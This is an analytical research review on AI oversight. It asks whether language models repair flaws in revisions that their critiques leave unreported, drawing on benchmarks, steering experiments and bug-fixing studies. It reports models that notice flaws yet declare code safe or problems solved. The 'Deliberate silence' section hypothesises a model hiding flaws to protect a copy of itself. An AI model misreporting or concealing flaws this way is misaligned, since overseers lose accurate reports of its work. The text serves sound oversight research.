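These high rates are weaker evidence than they appear, partly because the model had already solved every problem correctly, so a fresh answer would nearly always have avoided the error. But solving the problem again can't be the whole explanation. When the wrong number appeared twice instead of once, GPT-4's recovery rate on GSM8K fell from 79% to 26%, even though the question was still available. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, models sometimes recovered even with the question hidden, which also suggests that they use evidence in the reasoning itself.

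The more serious problem is that nobody asked these models for a critique. Yee and colleagues' recoveries all belong in the first column of the four-cell table, but without critiques we can't tell which row they belong in. A model that doesn't mention an error of 101 while solving a problem might well mention it first if someone asked what was wrong with the solution.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2026) shows that this is a real possibility. The study examined six models' solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, without planting any errors. One problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1, tried a single combination of numbers for *n* = 2, and then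 claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger value. Its final answer, *n* = 1, was correct, but it had not proved that larger values fail. When shown this step in a separate conversation, the same model agreed that the deduction was invalid.

Arcuschin and colleagues found the same thing when they used DeepSeek R1 to assess its own solutions. Neither model acknowledged the illogical steps in its solutions, but both could recognize them when asked. This is close to the category of flaws that a model flags but does not repair. The match is imperfect because no one asked the models for a revision, and the question pointed directly at the faulty step, which makes the flaw much easier to report than in an open-ended critique. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that a model would leave a flaw out of a critique just because it didn't mention the flaw in its solution.

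There is also some doubt about whether results on a model's own reasoning apply to an overseer that reads another model's work. *Self-Correction Bench* placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier text and compared how often the model still reached the correct answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

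*Self-Correction Bench* found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 models. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80% of a user's errors would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own text. The benchmark scores the final answer, so it doesn't separate flagged repairs from unflagged ones. But an effect this large suggests that an overseer's repair rate could differ substantially from the rates Yee and colleagues measured.

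### Noticing a flaw and leaving it in place

In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use "implicit vulnerability repair" to mean almost the opposite of unflagged repair, although the term sounds like a name for it. They gave 12 models the source code behind 23 real security vulnerabilities in Python projects and counted a patch as successful only if an attack that worked on the original program failed after the patch.

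One of the vulnerabilities was an inefficient regular expression, a pattern that a program uses to search text. An attacker could make the program unavailable to other users by sending text that takes it an extremely long time to process. DeepSeek R1 correctly recognized in its reasoning that the expression could run for a long time, but it concluded that the security risk was minimal and wrote no patch. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency to identify a problem and play it down in several other cases.

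These cases belong with the flaws that a model flags but does not repair, if a remark in its reasoning counts as a flag. The prompt allowed the model to return either a patch with no commentary or a fixed phrase meaning that the code needed no changes. DeepSeek R1 returned the phrase, as it would for a program it considered safe, so an overseer who saw only the final output would not have known about the flaws. If the prompt had required a revision, the model might have replaced the expression, and the diff would then have shown an overseer where to look.

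A model can also detect a flaw, try to repair it and fail, as Tao and colleagues' models did when they replaced one wrong mathematics answer with another. When told which answers were wrong, Mistral-Large, like Llama-3.1-405B, did worse than guessing, correcting 17.1% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 37.2%, only slightly better than chance. On a more subjective rating task, the models showed little sign of detecting their errors, changing wrong answers between 0.9 and 1.6 times as often as right ones. In *VulnRepairEval*, too, most failures occurred because the model never located the vulnerable code.

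## Evidence that finding the flaw is the harder part

A model that has not noticed a flaw cannot name it in a critique, and can repair it only by luck or by redoing the work. If noticing is the main obstacle, critiques and revisions should miss largely the same flaws, and an overseer who has read the critique would learn little more from a diff of the revision. There is strong evidence that noticing is a major obstacle. The best recent models repair most of the flaws that someone points out, but far fewer of those they have to find themselves.

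In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model alternately criticizes and rewrites its own answer, and reported better results on a range of tasks. Huang and colleagues countered that on reasoning problems, models often failed to improve their answers without reliable outside feedback. Tyen and colleagues then studied finding mistakes separately from correcting them. The models they tested were poor at finding the mistake in a chain of reasoning but could correct it when told where it was.

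### Problems with a checklist

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with 34 newer models and 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law essays from the California bar exam and university-level mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if a grading model, GPT-4.1, answers yes to all of them. Each model gave a first answer and then had four turns to revise it. In the unguided condition, it could revise its answer or stop. In the guided condition, it was told which checklist items it had failed. Two models were also tested in a condition in between, where they saw the whole checklist but had to work out which items they had failed.

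| Problems passed (%) | First answer | Fifth turn, unguided | Fifth turn, whole checklist | Fifth turn, failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | not tested | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | not tested | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | not tested | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

Without guidance, no model gained more than 2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 before rounding. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 81.7% of the problems after one revision. Lee and colleagues conclude from the whole-checklist condition that models have some ability to revise but struggle to identify what needs revising.

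In a further condition, models received feedback on only half of the checklist. They addressed those items accurately but still struggled with the others. Reluctance to revise cannot explain this result, because the models were already rewriting their answers and could have fixed the remaining flaws at the same time.

The guided scores probably exaggerate how well models can revise once they know where a flaw is, because a checklist item can also supply the correction. For most problems, Lee and colleagues had models draft the checklist from a reference answer and then edited it by hand. For example, the item "Does the summary mention that the setting is a video game?" would both identify an omission in the summary of the Minecraft story and provide the missing words. Some of the problems come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert-written questions. A model would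 seldom be able to correct its answer to one of these just by learning that it was wrong, so a pass rate of 98.4% is easier to explain if the feedback contained part of the solution.

Telling a model only that its answer is wrong helps much less than telling it what the error is. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated English requirements into a formal language for describing how a system should behave over time. After a wrong translation, they received either specific feedback about the error or a generic message that the translation was incorrect and they should try again. Specific feedback raised accuracy by 9.6 to 26.5 points more than the generic message, depending on the model.

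The unguided scores should also be interpreted with care, because revision was optional. Most models stopped around the third or fourth turn, usually with an answer that still failed. DeepSeek-R1 used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn, and its later reasoning showed far fewer signs of checking and self-correction. On one probability problem, it spent the third turn confirming that its earlier solution was "complete and correct". The gains were therefore small partly because models looked for flaws without finding them and partly because they didn't look very hard. All of these models were also revising their own answers, which may be harder than revising someone else's.

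Small net gains can conceal a larger number of repairs. Lee and colleagues tracked how DeepSeek-R1's results changed from one turn to the next:

| Change | First to second turn | Second to third turn |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1.4% | 8.1% |
| Right to wrong | 2.6% | 19.1% |
| Stayed wrong | 53.3% | 47.8% |
| Stayed right | 42.7% | 25.0% |

These figures probably count checklist items, because they imply that 45.3% were right at the start, while only 8.1% of whole answers passed. In the second revision, DeepSeek-R1 repaired about 14% of what was wrong and damaged about 43% of what was right. It was a bad reviser, but it did repair some flaws without feedback, which the overall score doesn't show. Unguided revision worked better in some fields, such as law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

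### Bugs with and without a report

Programming offers a natural version of the same comparison, since developers usually fix a bug after someone has reported it. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, Active-SWE, from real bugs in open-source projects. They gave coding agents a list of files to review but not the issue report that had led developers to the bug. On a subset of the tasks, they also tested three models with the report. The models fixed 57% to 59% of the bugs with a report and 17% to 26% without one, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best in both conditions.

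On the main set of 400 tasks, where no model had a report, Claude Opus 4.8 again did best of the 17 models but fixed only 20.0%. And it had considerable help, because the list contained exactly the files that the developers had changed in their own fix. When Li and colleagues had GLM-5.2 review all the source files in a project instead, its success rate fell from 15.0% to 2.5%.

Agents that missed the recorded bug often found a different one. Human experts compared the valid bugs the agents found with the recorded ones, and the two matched in 48.0% of cases for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 9.6% for GPT-5.5. A model can therefore score low on the recorded bugs and still find other valid ones. Those might be useful to an overseer, but they don't count towards flagging or repairing the recorded bug.

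*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 200 web applications and found an even wider gap. The bugs appear only when someone uses the application in a particular way, so an agent has to try it out in a browser as well as read the code. The agent's instructions name only a product area, such as board sharing in the project-management tool Focalboard. The best of 15 agents repaired 59.0% of the bugs. Five of the others repaired between 35.0% and 51.5%, but when the instructions described the bug, they repaired 96.0% to 96.5%.

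The bug in Focalboard shows that agents can have difficulty recognizing a flaw even when they have the evidence. When one user shared a board with another, the board didn't appear in the second user's sidebar. Yao and colleagues inspected the work of four agents, and all four had reached the sidebar where the board was missing. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 recognized the bug and fixed it. Claude Opus 5 concluded that the behavior was intended because the project's existing tests expected the sidebar to stay the same. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other bugs without comment.

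As with the checklists, the detailed instructions revealed more than the existence of the bug. For Focalboard, the agent was instructed to make sharing a board also add it to the new member's default sidebar category. That was exactly the missing step, and the developers fixed the bug with a single function call. Real bug reports often contain similar hints. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) removed different kinds of information from reports and found that most removals made little difference, but removing suggested fixes made agents less effective, especially when clues about the location were also removed. Part of the benefit of a report therefore comes from help with the repair, so the comparison between reported and unreported bugs overstates how much of the difficulty lies in finding them.

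Noticing that a program misbehaves is different from locating the code responsible. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, gave agents a bug report or a failing test and recorded whether they opened a file that the correct fix would change. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the agents did so in 88.6% to 99.4% of cases without further help. Adding a list of suspicious locations from specialized tools changed the share of bugs repaired by between −4.45 and +0.40 percentage points. Agents that know the symptom can usually find the code, so the bottleneck in the web applications was recognizing the symptom. Critiques also depend on recognizing the symptom, which is the best reason to expect that critiques and revisions will miss the same bugs.

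### When the model knows the flaw and still fails

Finding the flaw is not the only obstacle, however. Wang and colleagues sorted the attempts of six reasoning models on their 23 security vulnerabilities by what went wrong. Across all six models, the results add up as follows:

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never found the vulnerable code | 92 | 67% |
| Found it but wrote a faulty patch | 32 | 23% |
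| Repaired it | 14 | 10% |
| Total | 138 | 100% |

The models found about a third of the vulnerabilities. They found the vulnerable code in 46 attempts and repaired it in 14 of those (30%), so by this measure finding and repairing were about equally hard. Some of the faulty patches had only formatting errors, such as missing line numbers, and a few would have passed with a more forgiving format. The first row also includes some flaws that a model did notice, such as the inefficient regular expression that DeepSeek R1 dismissed.

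Wang and colleagues also tried to help the models find more vulnerabilities. Naming the type of vulnerability in the prompt had mixed effects. Letting models work in several rounds, with feedback from running code, cut the share of vulnerable programs that DeepSeek V3 declared safe from 87% to 26% and raised its repairs from three to six. DeepSeek R1 stopped declaring programs safe altogether, but its repairs fell from four to one.

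In other studies, the systems did not have to find the flaws themselves. *Beyond Localization* (2026) gave three automated repair systems the true location of each bug in a set of 300, and the systems still fixed only 39.0% to 43.0% of them. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, used writing tasks with simple rules, such as producing a text of an exact length that includes certain words. After each attempt, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to correct them. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but the average for 19 models was 55.5%.

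Some of the weaker models hardly responded to the feedback. When the program prompted Qwen3 30B-A3B to change its length by anywhere from ten words fewer to twenty words more, its typical revision left the word count unchanged. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 8B met the length requirements in 79.4% of cases, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, met them in 30.0%. The claim that models can fix flaws pointed out to them is therefore limited to the strongest recent models, and to flaws whose description makes the correction fairly clear. An overseer built on a small, cheap model might well flag flaws that it could not repair.

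### Are the repaired flaws the ones a critique would flag?

These experiments can show that unguided revision repairs few flaws, which limits how often a model can be repairing flaws it would not flag in a critique. Because they include no separate critiques, they can't establish whether a critique would have flagged the flaws the model did repair.

As in the four-cell table, the totals don't show how many bugs were both flagged and repaired. If a model's critiques flag 30 of 100 bugs and its revisions repair 20, the best repair rate in Active-SWE, the revisions could have repaired anywhere from none to 20 of the 70 unflagged bugs, or up to 29%. Someone who thinks both outputs depend mainly on noticing the bug would expect a figure near the low end, but that assumes the theory being tested.

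Li and colleagues report that models that located more bugs tended to repair more, and that the bugs they located were more likely to be fixed. This doesn't settle whether finding the flaw is harder, because the study infers location from the patch. It counts a bug as located if the agent edited at least half of the places that the developers' fix changed. An agent that repaired a bug without being able to describe it would therefore get credit for locating it. Some successful repairs fell outside the developers' locations and counted as not located. The instructions told agents to document each bug as well as fix it, but the scores use only the patches and the accompanying tests. Someone would have to read the agents' descriptions to learn which of the repaired bugs they had flagged.

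*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat more direct evidence from mathematics, programming and puzzles. Thirteen models had up to ten attempts at each problem, stopping as soon as a checker accepted an answer. Without any feedback on what was wrong, their scores rose by 7.6 to 20.7 points on average, depending on the type of problem. When a model also wrote feedback on its own failed attempts, the average gain was at most 6.0 points larger. Feedback from the most helpful other model added 9.9 to 17.3 points.

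The models' own critiques contributed little, although better critiques would have helped. Perhaps the critiques missed the flaws that were hardest to repair, or mostly identified flaws that the models would have repaired anyway. The gains without feedback don't show which explanation is right, because the checker told the models that their previous answer was wrong, and many of the later successes may have come from solving the problem from scratch.

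The best available clue is in the records of the agents that tested web applications. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna read what 14 of their agents did and judge, with a description of the bug to hand, how far each had got. The shares are cumulative, so a run counts at one stage only if it also passed all the earlier ones:

| Stage | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Reached the faulty feature | 75.4% |
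| Identified the faulty behavior | 50.0% |
| Identified the root cause | 43.8% |
| Repaired the bug | 41.0% |
| Also kept nearby features working | 40.8% |

The largest drop comes at identifying the behavior, which is consistent with the view that noticing the flaw is the main problem. Agents that found the root cause produced a working repair in 93% of cases (40.8 out of 43.8).

However, the agents' overall success rate was higher than 40.8%, averaging 47.7% across all 15 agents. The stage analysis left out one agent, and whichever it was, the other 14 must have averaged between 46.9% and 49.1%. So in roughly 6% to 8% of runs, the agent produced a working repair even though the judge did not credit it with all three kinds of identification. The judge withheld that credit in 56.2% of runs, so agents repaired the bug in about 11% to 15% of those runs.

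This is the closest any of these studies comes to the probability that a model repairs a flaw it has not flagged, but the estimate is rough. An agent that described the missing board correctly but blamed the wrong part of the code would count as not having identified the bug, even though a critique with the same description would have flagged it. The judge may also have overlooked some identifications. Other repairs may have been side effects of broad rewriting, since agents changed much more code when they had to search. GPT-5.6 Luna's median patch changed 49 lines with the vague instructions and 13 with the detailed ones. On the other hand, these agents could run the application and test their changes before stopping. An overseer writing a critique from the code alone would probably identify fewer of the bugs, leaving more unflagged bugs that a revision could repair.

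## Why repairing and reporting can come apart

There are at least six reasons why a model might repair a flaw that its critique leaves out, and they call for different remedies. A better prompt may be enough if the model noticed the flaw but thought it too small to mention, but rewording the request won't help if the model never noticed it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on related questions, so further tests are needed to distinguish between the explanations.

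### Rewriting toward the usual version

A language model generates text by producing likely continuations, so when it rewrites a whole program, it may write each part in the form most common in its training data. If the flaw departed from that form, the rewrite removes it without the model having detected it.

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small, older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, repeatedly debug 800 C++ programs with no memory of earlier rounds. In one format, the model rewrote the whole file without comment. In the other, it named the most important bug and replaced only the affected lines. The second format led to many more cycles, in which the model made a change and later undid it. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model often encodes only one of the many correct ways to write a program. It writes that version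 when given the whole file, but when it can change only a few lines, it has to work within someone else's version and may mistake an unfamiliar approach for a wrong one. The cycles fit this hypothesis but don't test it, and only a minority of the incorrect programs ever became correct.

Revisions may also keep little of the original answer. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failed solutions from a model's first attempts. Only 32.9% contained a false equation that the researchers could locate, and in about half of those, the false equation was the first step. At most 16% of the failures therefore had a sound beginning for a revision to preserve. In the rest, a repair amounted to a new attempt at the whole problem. Retrying with a diagnosis succeeded in 18.5% of cases, compared with 15.1% without one. When a revision is a new attempt, a flaw can disappear without the model noticing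 it. The comparison with a fresh answer is meant to detect this.

A sharper test uses tasks whose correct answer is unusual. Wang-Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a program that prints "Hello, Word!", and the model called this a typo and changed it to "Hello, World!". If the instructions had said that the program greets users of a word processor called Word, "Hello, Word!" would have been correct, and a model that habitually rewrites toward the usual version would have introduced an error. If the program had wrongly printed "Hello, World!", the same habit would have left the flaw in place. Unflagged repairs that come from this habit should therefore be common when the flaw is unusual and rare when the correct answer is unusual.

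*One Scale, Four Texts* comes close to this test. It studied gaps and overlaps in schemes for grading diabetic eye disease. In the English scheme, for example, no retinopathy grade fits an eye whose only abnormality is a fatty deposit away from the center of the retina. The lowest grade requires no signs of disease, and the next allows such a deposit only alongside other signs, so the right answer is "none", which is unusual for a grading scheme. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next gave a single grade for 34 of the 40 items with a gap or overlap, even though the prompt told it to apply the text exactly as written. With reasoning turned on, it did so for only 12. The model usually gave the expected kind of answer by default, but it could recognize many of the defects when it reasoned first.

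### The "buggy code" direction

Wang-Lin and colleagues found that, in at least one setting, a model's belief about whether a program has a bug greatly affects its edits. The belief should have little effect if rewriting alone removed flaws.

They first asked Qwen2.5-7B whether each program contained a bug, with "Y" or "N" as the only permitted answers. They kept the programs for which the model gave one of the two letters a probability above 0.9. They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally at each layer as it processes text, and subtracted one group's average from the other's:

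v = (mean activation for programs believed buggy) − (mean activation for programs believed bug-free)

The result is a direction in activation space, and a program's position along it indicates how strongly the model represents the program as buggy. Around layer 19, this position separated the two groups almost perfectly. In layers 19 to 22, the direction was no more similar to the one that favors "Y" over "N" in the output than a random direction would be, which suggests that it didn't encode only the letters.

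Researchers can add or subtract such a direction while a model is running, a technique called steering. When Wang-Lin and colleagues subtracted it at layer 22, the model stopped editing completely, so it broke no correct programs and repaired no incorrect ones. Adding the direction increased the rounds of editing only slightly, partly because the model began trying to replace lines that weren't in the program.

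Steering also changed what Qwen2.5-7B wrote about the code. With the direction subtracted, it wrote that the "Hello, Word!" program was intended to print "Hello, World!" but that the string was correct. Adding the direction led it to write that a bug-free "Hello, World!" program "is correct and contains a bug".

The direction tracks the model's judgment of the code rather than whether the code works. Wang-Lin and colleagues built it from the model's own answers, so a buggy program that the model confidently judged bug-free went into the bug-free group. The result is therefore no evidence that the model detects bugs it fails to report.

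The steering experiment suggests that reporting and repairing can depend on the same belief, since subtracting the direction suppressed both. However, the model had to describe each bug before fixing it, and the experiment did not cover whole-file rewriting, where the model gives no description. A useful next step would be to subtract the direction while a model rewrites whole files. If the model still repaired flaws after it had stopped representing the code as buggy, rewriting toward the usual version would be the better explanation. If the repairs stopped, they probably depended on a belief that the critique had failed to express, although steering might also make the model simply copy its input.

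### Memorized fixes

A model's training data may also include the flaw and its fix. Many benchmarks use bugs from open-source projects whose fixes have been online for years. A model that has memorized the repaired program can reproduce it without working out what was wrong.

In *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, Camporese and Massacci (2025) suspect that much of language models' success at repairing security vulnerabilities comes from memorization. Their example is a nine-line Java function that converts a list of objects to numbers. The flaw is on line 6, which treats every object as a number without checking. They told GPT-3.5 that the flaw was on line 2, which contains only an opening bracket, and it still produced the developers' fix. They ask how likely this would be without memorization.

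When the prompt pointed to a bracket above the flaw, GPT-3.5 may well have found nothing wrong there and looked further down to the unchecked assumption, since the function is short. It also described that assumption in its explanations, so this isn't an example of a model repairing a flaw without reporting it. When the prompt pointed to the return statement below the flaw instead, GPT-3.5 blamed the return statement and wrote a wrong patch. Camporese and Massacci expected pointers below the flaw to be more disruptive, but a model reciting a fix should not have been affected by either pointer.

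The example comes from Camporese and Massacci's registered plan for a replication study, which has no results yet. They intend to move the marked line by two, four or eight lines in either direction. If models repair from memory, small and large shifts should make equally little difference. The study will also use altered versions of the programs, such as ones with variable names translated out of English, for which no fixes have been published. These versions help to distinguish memory of a specific fix from knowledge of what such programs usually look like, because renaming variables changes the text a model may have memorized but not the structure of the code. To apply the design to unflagged repair, researchers would also need to collect critiques and include bugs discovered after the model's training data ended.

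Arcuschin and colleagues provide some evidence that memorization matters. They searched models' solutions for what they call restoration errors, where a model makes a mistake in one step and silently corrects it later. They found none, except in cases where the question had probably been in the training data. Yee and colleagues, by contrast, observed high rates of silent correction after planting errors. The difference suggests that models may seldom silently correct their own natural errors unless they already know the answer. But memorization can't explain every silent correction, because Phan and colleagues' models recovered from planted errors in some newly written problems.

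### Knowledge that a model cannot put into words

A model might detect a flaw but be unable to describe it. Saunders and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach, which has no way to reveal a bad output when the model "cannot put into words what the problem is". They think this may be a central difficulty in making AI systems safe, and they expect the gap between verdicts and critiques to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

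*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a fuller account of the problem. It describes a hypothetical model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. People use the predictions to choose actions that lead to good-looking outcomes. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is really happening. The model has information about the tampering, but this information doesn't appear in the predicted images, which are all that people see. This thought experiment shows only that a system could use information that people would badly want but have no way to receive.

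This explanation accounts better for gaps between verdicts and critiques than for repairs of flaws the model didn't report. Recognizing a labeler's writing style, as in Saunders and colleagues' example, can make a model's verdict more accurate but gives the model nothing specific to repair.

A model may be able to fix a flaw without knowing why it is a flaw, much as a native English speaker can change "a red big car" to "a big red car" without knowing the rule about adjective order. The speaker can still say that the phrase should be "a big red car", and a model can likewise quote its corrected phrase in a critique, so not knowing the reason need not prevent it from flagging the flaw. An experimenter could ask for critiques in two forms, one that has to explain what is wrong and one that may simply propose replacement wording. If the model flags many more of the flaws that its revisions repair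 when using the second form, the difficulty lies in explaining them. If it flags no more, it was probably not aware of those flaws when it wrote the critique.

Another check is to show the model a correct critique among several false ones. If it reliably picks the correct one, the flaw can be described in words the model understands, and the model's difficulty was in producing that description.

### A higher bar for speaking than for editing

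A critic may also detect a possible problem but omit it as not worth mentioning. Developers have good reason to encourage this, since reviewers stop reading comments when too many are trivial or mistaken. Saunders and colleagues checked whether their critic was too "nit-picky" by asking labelers whether each critique was clearly and unambiguously helpful. They used the answers only for evaluation, but a critic trained on such ratings would learn to omit doubtful and minor complaints.

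A simple calculation shows how this could produce unflagged repairs. Suppose a model gives a passage a probability p of being flawed. A correct comment has a benefit b and a mistaken one has a cost c. Commenting is worthwhile when

p · b > (1 − p) · c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c).

If a mistaken comment does as much harm as a correct one does good, commenting is worthwhile only when the passage is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If a correct edit does the same good but an unnecessary one does only a tenth of the harm, the threshold for editing is about 9%. A model using these thresholds would reword a passage it thinks has a 30% chance of being wrong, but wouldn't comment on it. Models don't necessarily make this calculation, but training that penalizes mistaken comments more than needless edits could have the same effect. A model can also notice a problem without fixing it, as DeepSeek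 R1 did with the inefficient regular expression. Some caution about editing makes sense when an unnecessary edit might break a working program.

No study among those covered here tests this explanation directly, but *One Scale, Four Texts* shows how easily a prompt can change what a model reports. One version of the prompt asked models to apply the grading text exactly as written, and the other cast them as experienced graders. The rest of the prompt was identical. These are the numbers of defective items, out of 40, for which each model gave a single grade without reporting the defect:

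| Model | Reasoning | Told to apply the text literally | Cast as an experienced grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | off | 34 | 34 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | on | 12 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 37 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | on | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | on | 11 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | on | 6 | 13 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each left about twice as many defects unreported when given the role of a grader. Both reported those defects when told to read literally, so they were able to do so. An experienced grader's job is to grade eyes, not to criticize the scheme, so the role may have made the models less willing to mention problems. It may equally have stopped them from looking for any.

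To test whether a high bar for reporting explains the unreported flaws, an experimenter can ask the critic to list every doubt, however small, and give each a probability. Flaws that the model had noticed but held back should then appear, likely with low probabilities. There may be many of these, since the ten passages GPT-5 listed as suspicious included the planted error about four times as often as its first choice alone did. But lowering the bar also produces more complaints about sound work, which the experimenter has to count too.

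### Ability that the prompt does not trigger

A model may be able to find a flaw but not look for it, because nothing in its instructions or training prompts it to check. *Self-Correction Bench* shows this most clearly, although it compares two sources of an error rather than critiques with revisions. When a user's message stated that 1 + 1 is 3, a model replied that this was incorrect. When the same statement was at the start of the model's own reply, the model ended its turn without correcting it. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without built-in reasoning, but these models plainly had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left in place.

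Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the correct answer in 4.5% of cases, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%. With reasoning mode on, the figure was 89.4%.

The study traces the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of training examples for models without built-in reasoning, the typical example contains no correction markers such as "Wait". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on their own errors. Reinforcement learning probably helps, because it rewards a correct final answer even if the model made and corrected a mistake along the way.

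The 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in practice, because the study planted the errors. The study also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same models saw these errors as someone else's work, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A reasoning model overseeing another model's work should be much less prone to the failure that the 64.5% figure measures, although its critique prompt could still fail to make it check the right things.

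Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, found a failure of that kind in much newer systems. They had AI agents write programs that carry out a task without further help from the agent, such as playing the video game Seaquest. The agents also had to write checks to run alongside each program and test its assumptions. Cao and colleagues then changed the environment so that the programs failed. In one case, divers the player's submarine was meant to rescue began swimming away from it. One program's check tested whether reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board. The submarine never reached a diver again, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm while rescues fell to zero.

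When Cao and colleagues called the agent back without telling it what had changed, it usually repaired the program. OpenAI's agent Codex repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest and all 55 in AppWorld, where programs compile reports from simulated apps. The comparison between reporting and repairing was uneven because Codex wrote the checks before the change but could run the failing program when repairing it. The checks were also code rather than critiques.

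What connects the experiment to critiques is the effect of one added paragraph, which told the agent that a broken check was the only thing that would call it back. The share of failures that went unreported by new Codex programs changed as follows:

| Domain | Standard instructions | Purpose of the checks explained |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 69% | 6% |
| AppWorld | 95% | 0% |

Codex could write good checks but didn't do so until the prompt explained what they were for. Three open models didn't respond to the explanation in the same way and still missed 84% to 100% of failures in AppWorld, so a better prompt helps only if the model is already able to write good checks.

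The experiment also helps distinguish an ability that was not triggered from a high threshold for reporting. If the original checks had detected the failures but their alarm threshold had been too high, lowering it would have fixed the checks. Cao and colleagues found no threshold that made them a usable alarm. The informed programs contained new kinds of checks, such as whether rescues were still happening within a time limit, and raised alarms in only 10% of unchanged Seaquest episodes. When Codex was told to monitor everything, its monitors caught every failure but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes. The same comparison would work for critiques. A prompt that directs a model to the right places should reveal more real flaws with few extra complaints about sound outputs, while a prompt that only lowers the threshold for reporting should increase both.

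### Deliberate silence

Finally, a model might notice a flaw but not report it because reporting would conflict with one of its goals. For example, it might have the goal of protecting the reputation of the model that wrote the output, especially if that model is a copy of itself.

Direct evidence on why models repair a problem without reporting the flaw is lacking. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models sometimes recognize a contradiction in a problem and still report the problem as solved. The study classifies some of these answers as repairs because the numbers fit a consistent version of the problem. In one of them, the model treats a mechanical fit as loose and gives its remaining pressure as zero. The models may have had a motive to conceal the contradiction, but a habit of always giving an answer would produce the same response.

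Deliberate silence is also an odd explanation when a model repairs a flaw it did not report. If the model's goal were to preserve a security hole, closing it would defeat that goal, and the diff would show the overseer where the hole had been. Leaving the hole unmentioned in the critique and unrepaired in the revision would serve the goal better, since comparing the two outputs would then reveal nothing. Deliberately hiding a flaw while repairing it makes sense only if the goal is to remove the flaw without anyone learning that it existed, for example to cover for another model.

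An experimenter could test whether a model withholds criticism to protect the author by changing the consequences of a correct critique. In one condition, the model learns that every confirmed flaw will count against the author, which is a copy of itself. In the other, reports have no consequences for the author. A model that stays silent to avoid making mistaken complaints should still report the flaws it is sure of in both conditions. A model protecting the author should repair even those flaws without reporting them in the first condition. The result would be hard to interpret if the model recognized the experiment, since it could then report everything during the test.

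## Whether a revision's diff can serve as a warning signal

When a direct revision changes a passage that the same model's critique never mentions, an overseer could take the change as a hint that the passage is flawed and look there first. Using diffs as warnings in this way depends on four premises:

1. Models change flawed outputs more than sound ones.
2. The changes fall on the flaws.
3. An overseer can tell repairs from other edits.
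4. All this still holds after developers train models against the signal, for instance by rewarding outputs that provoke few changes.

A diff could still be somewhat useful if only part of this is true. If models change flawed programs more than correct ones, but in the wrong places, the overseer learns which programs to check but not which lines.

### Do models leave sound outputs alone?

In their repeated-debugging experiment, Wang-Lin and colleagues also measured how often revision repairs wrong programs and how often it breaks correct ones. The programs were 40 submissions to each of 20 programming-contest problems, and a program counted as correct if it passed every hidden test. If Cₜ is the program after t rounds, then

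repair rate = P(Cₜ₊₁ is correct | Cₜ is incorrect)

damage rate = P(Cₜ₊₁ is incorrect | Cₜ is correct)

These are the rates for snippet edits (search and replace) and whole-file rewrites when the models always chose the most probable next token:

| Model | Edit format | Starting program | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | search and replace | correct | 0.062 | 0.293 |
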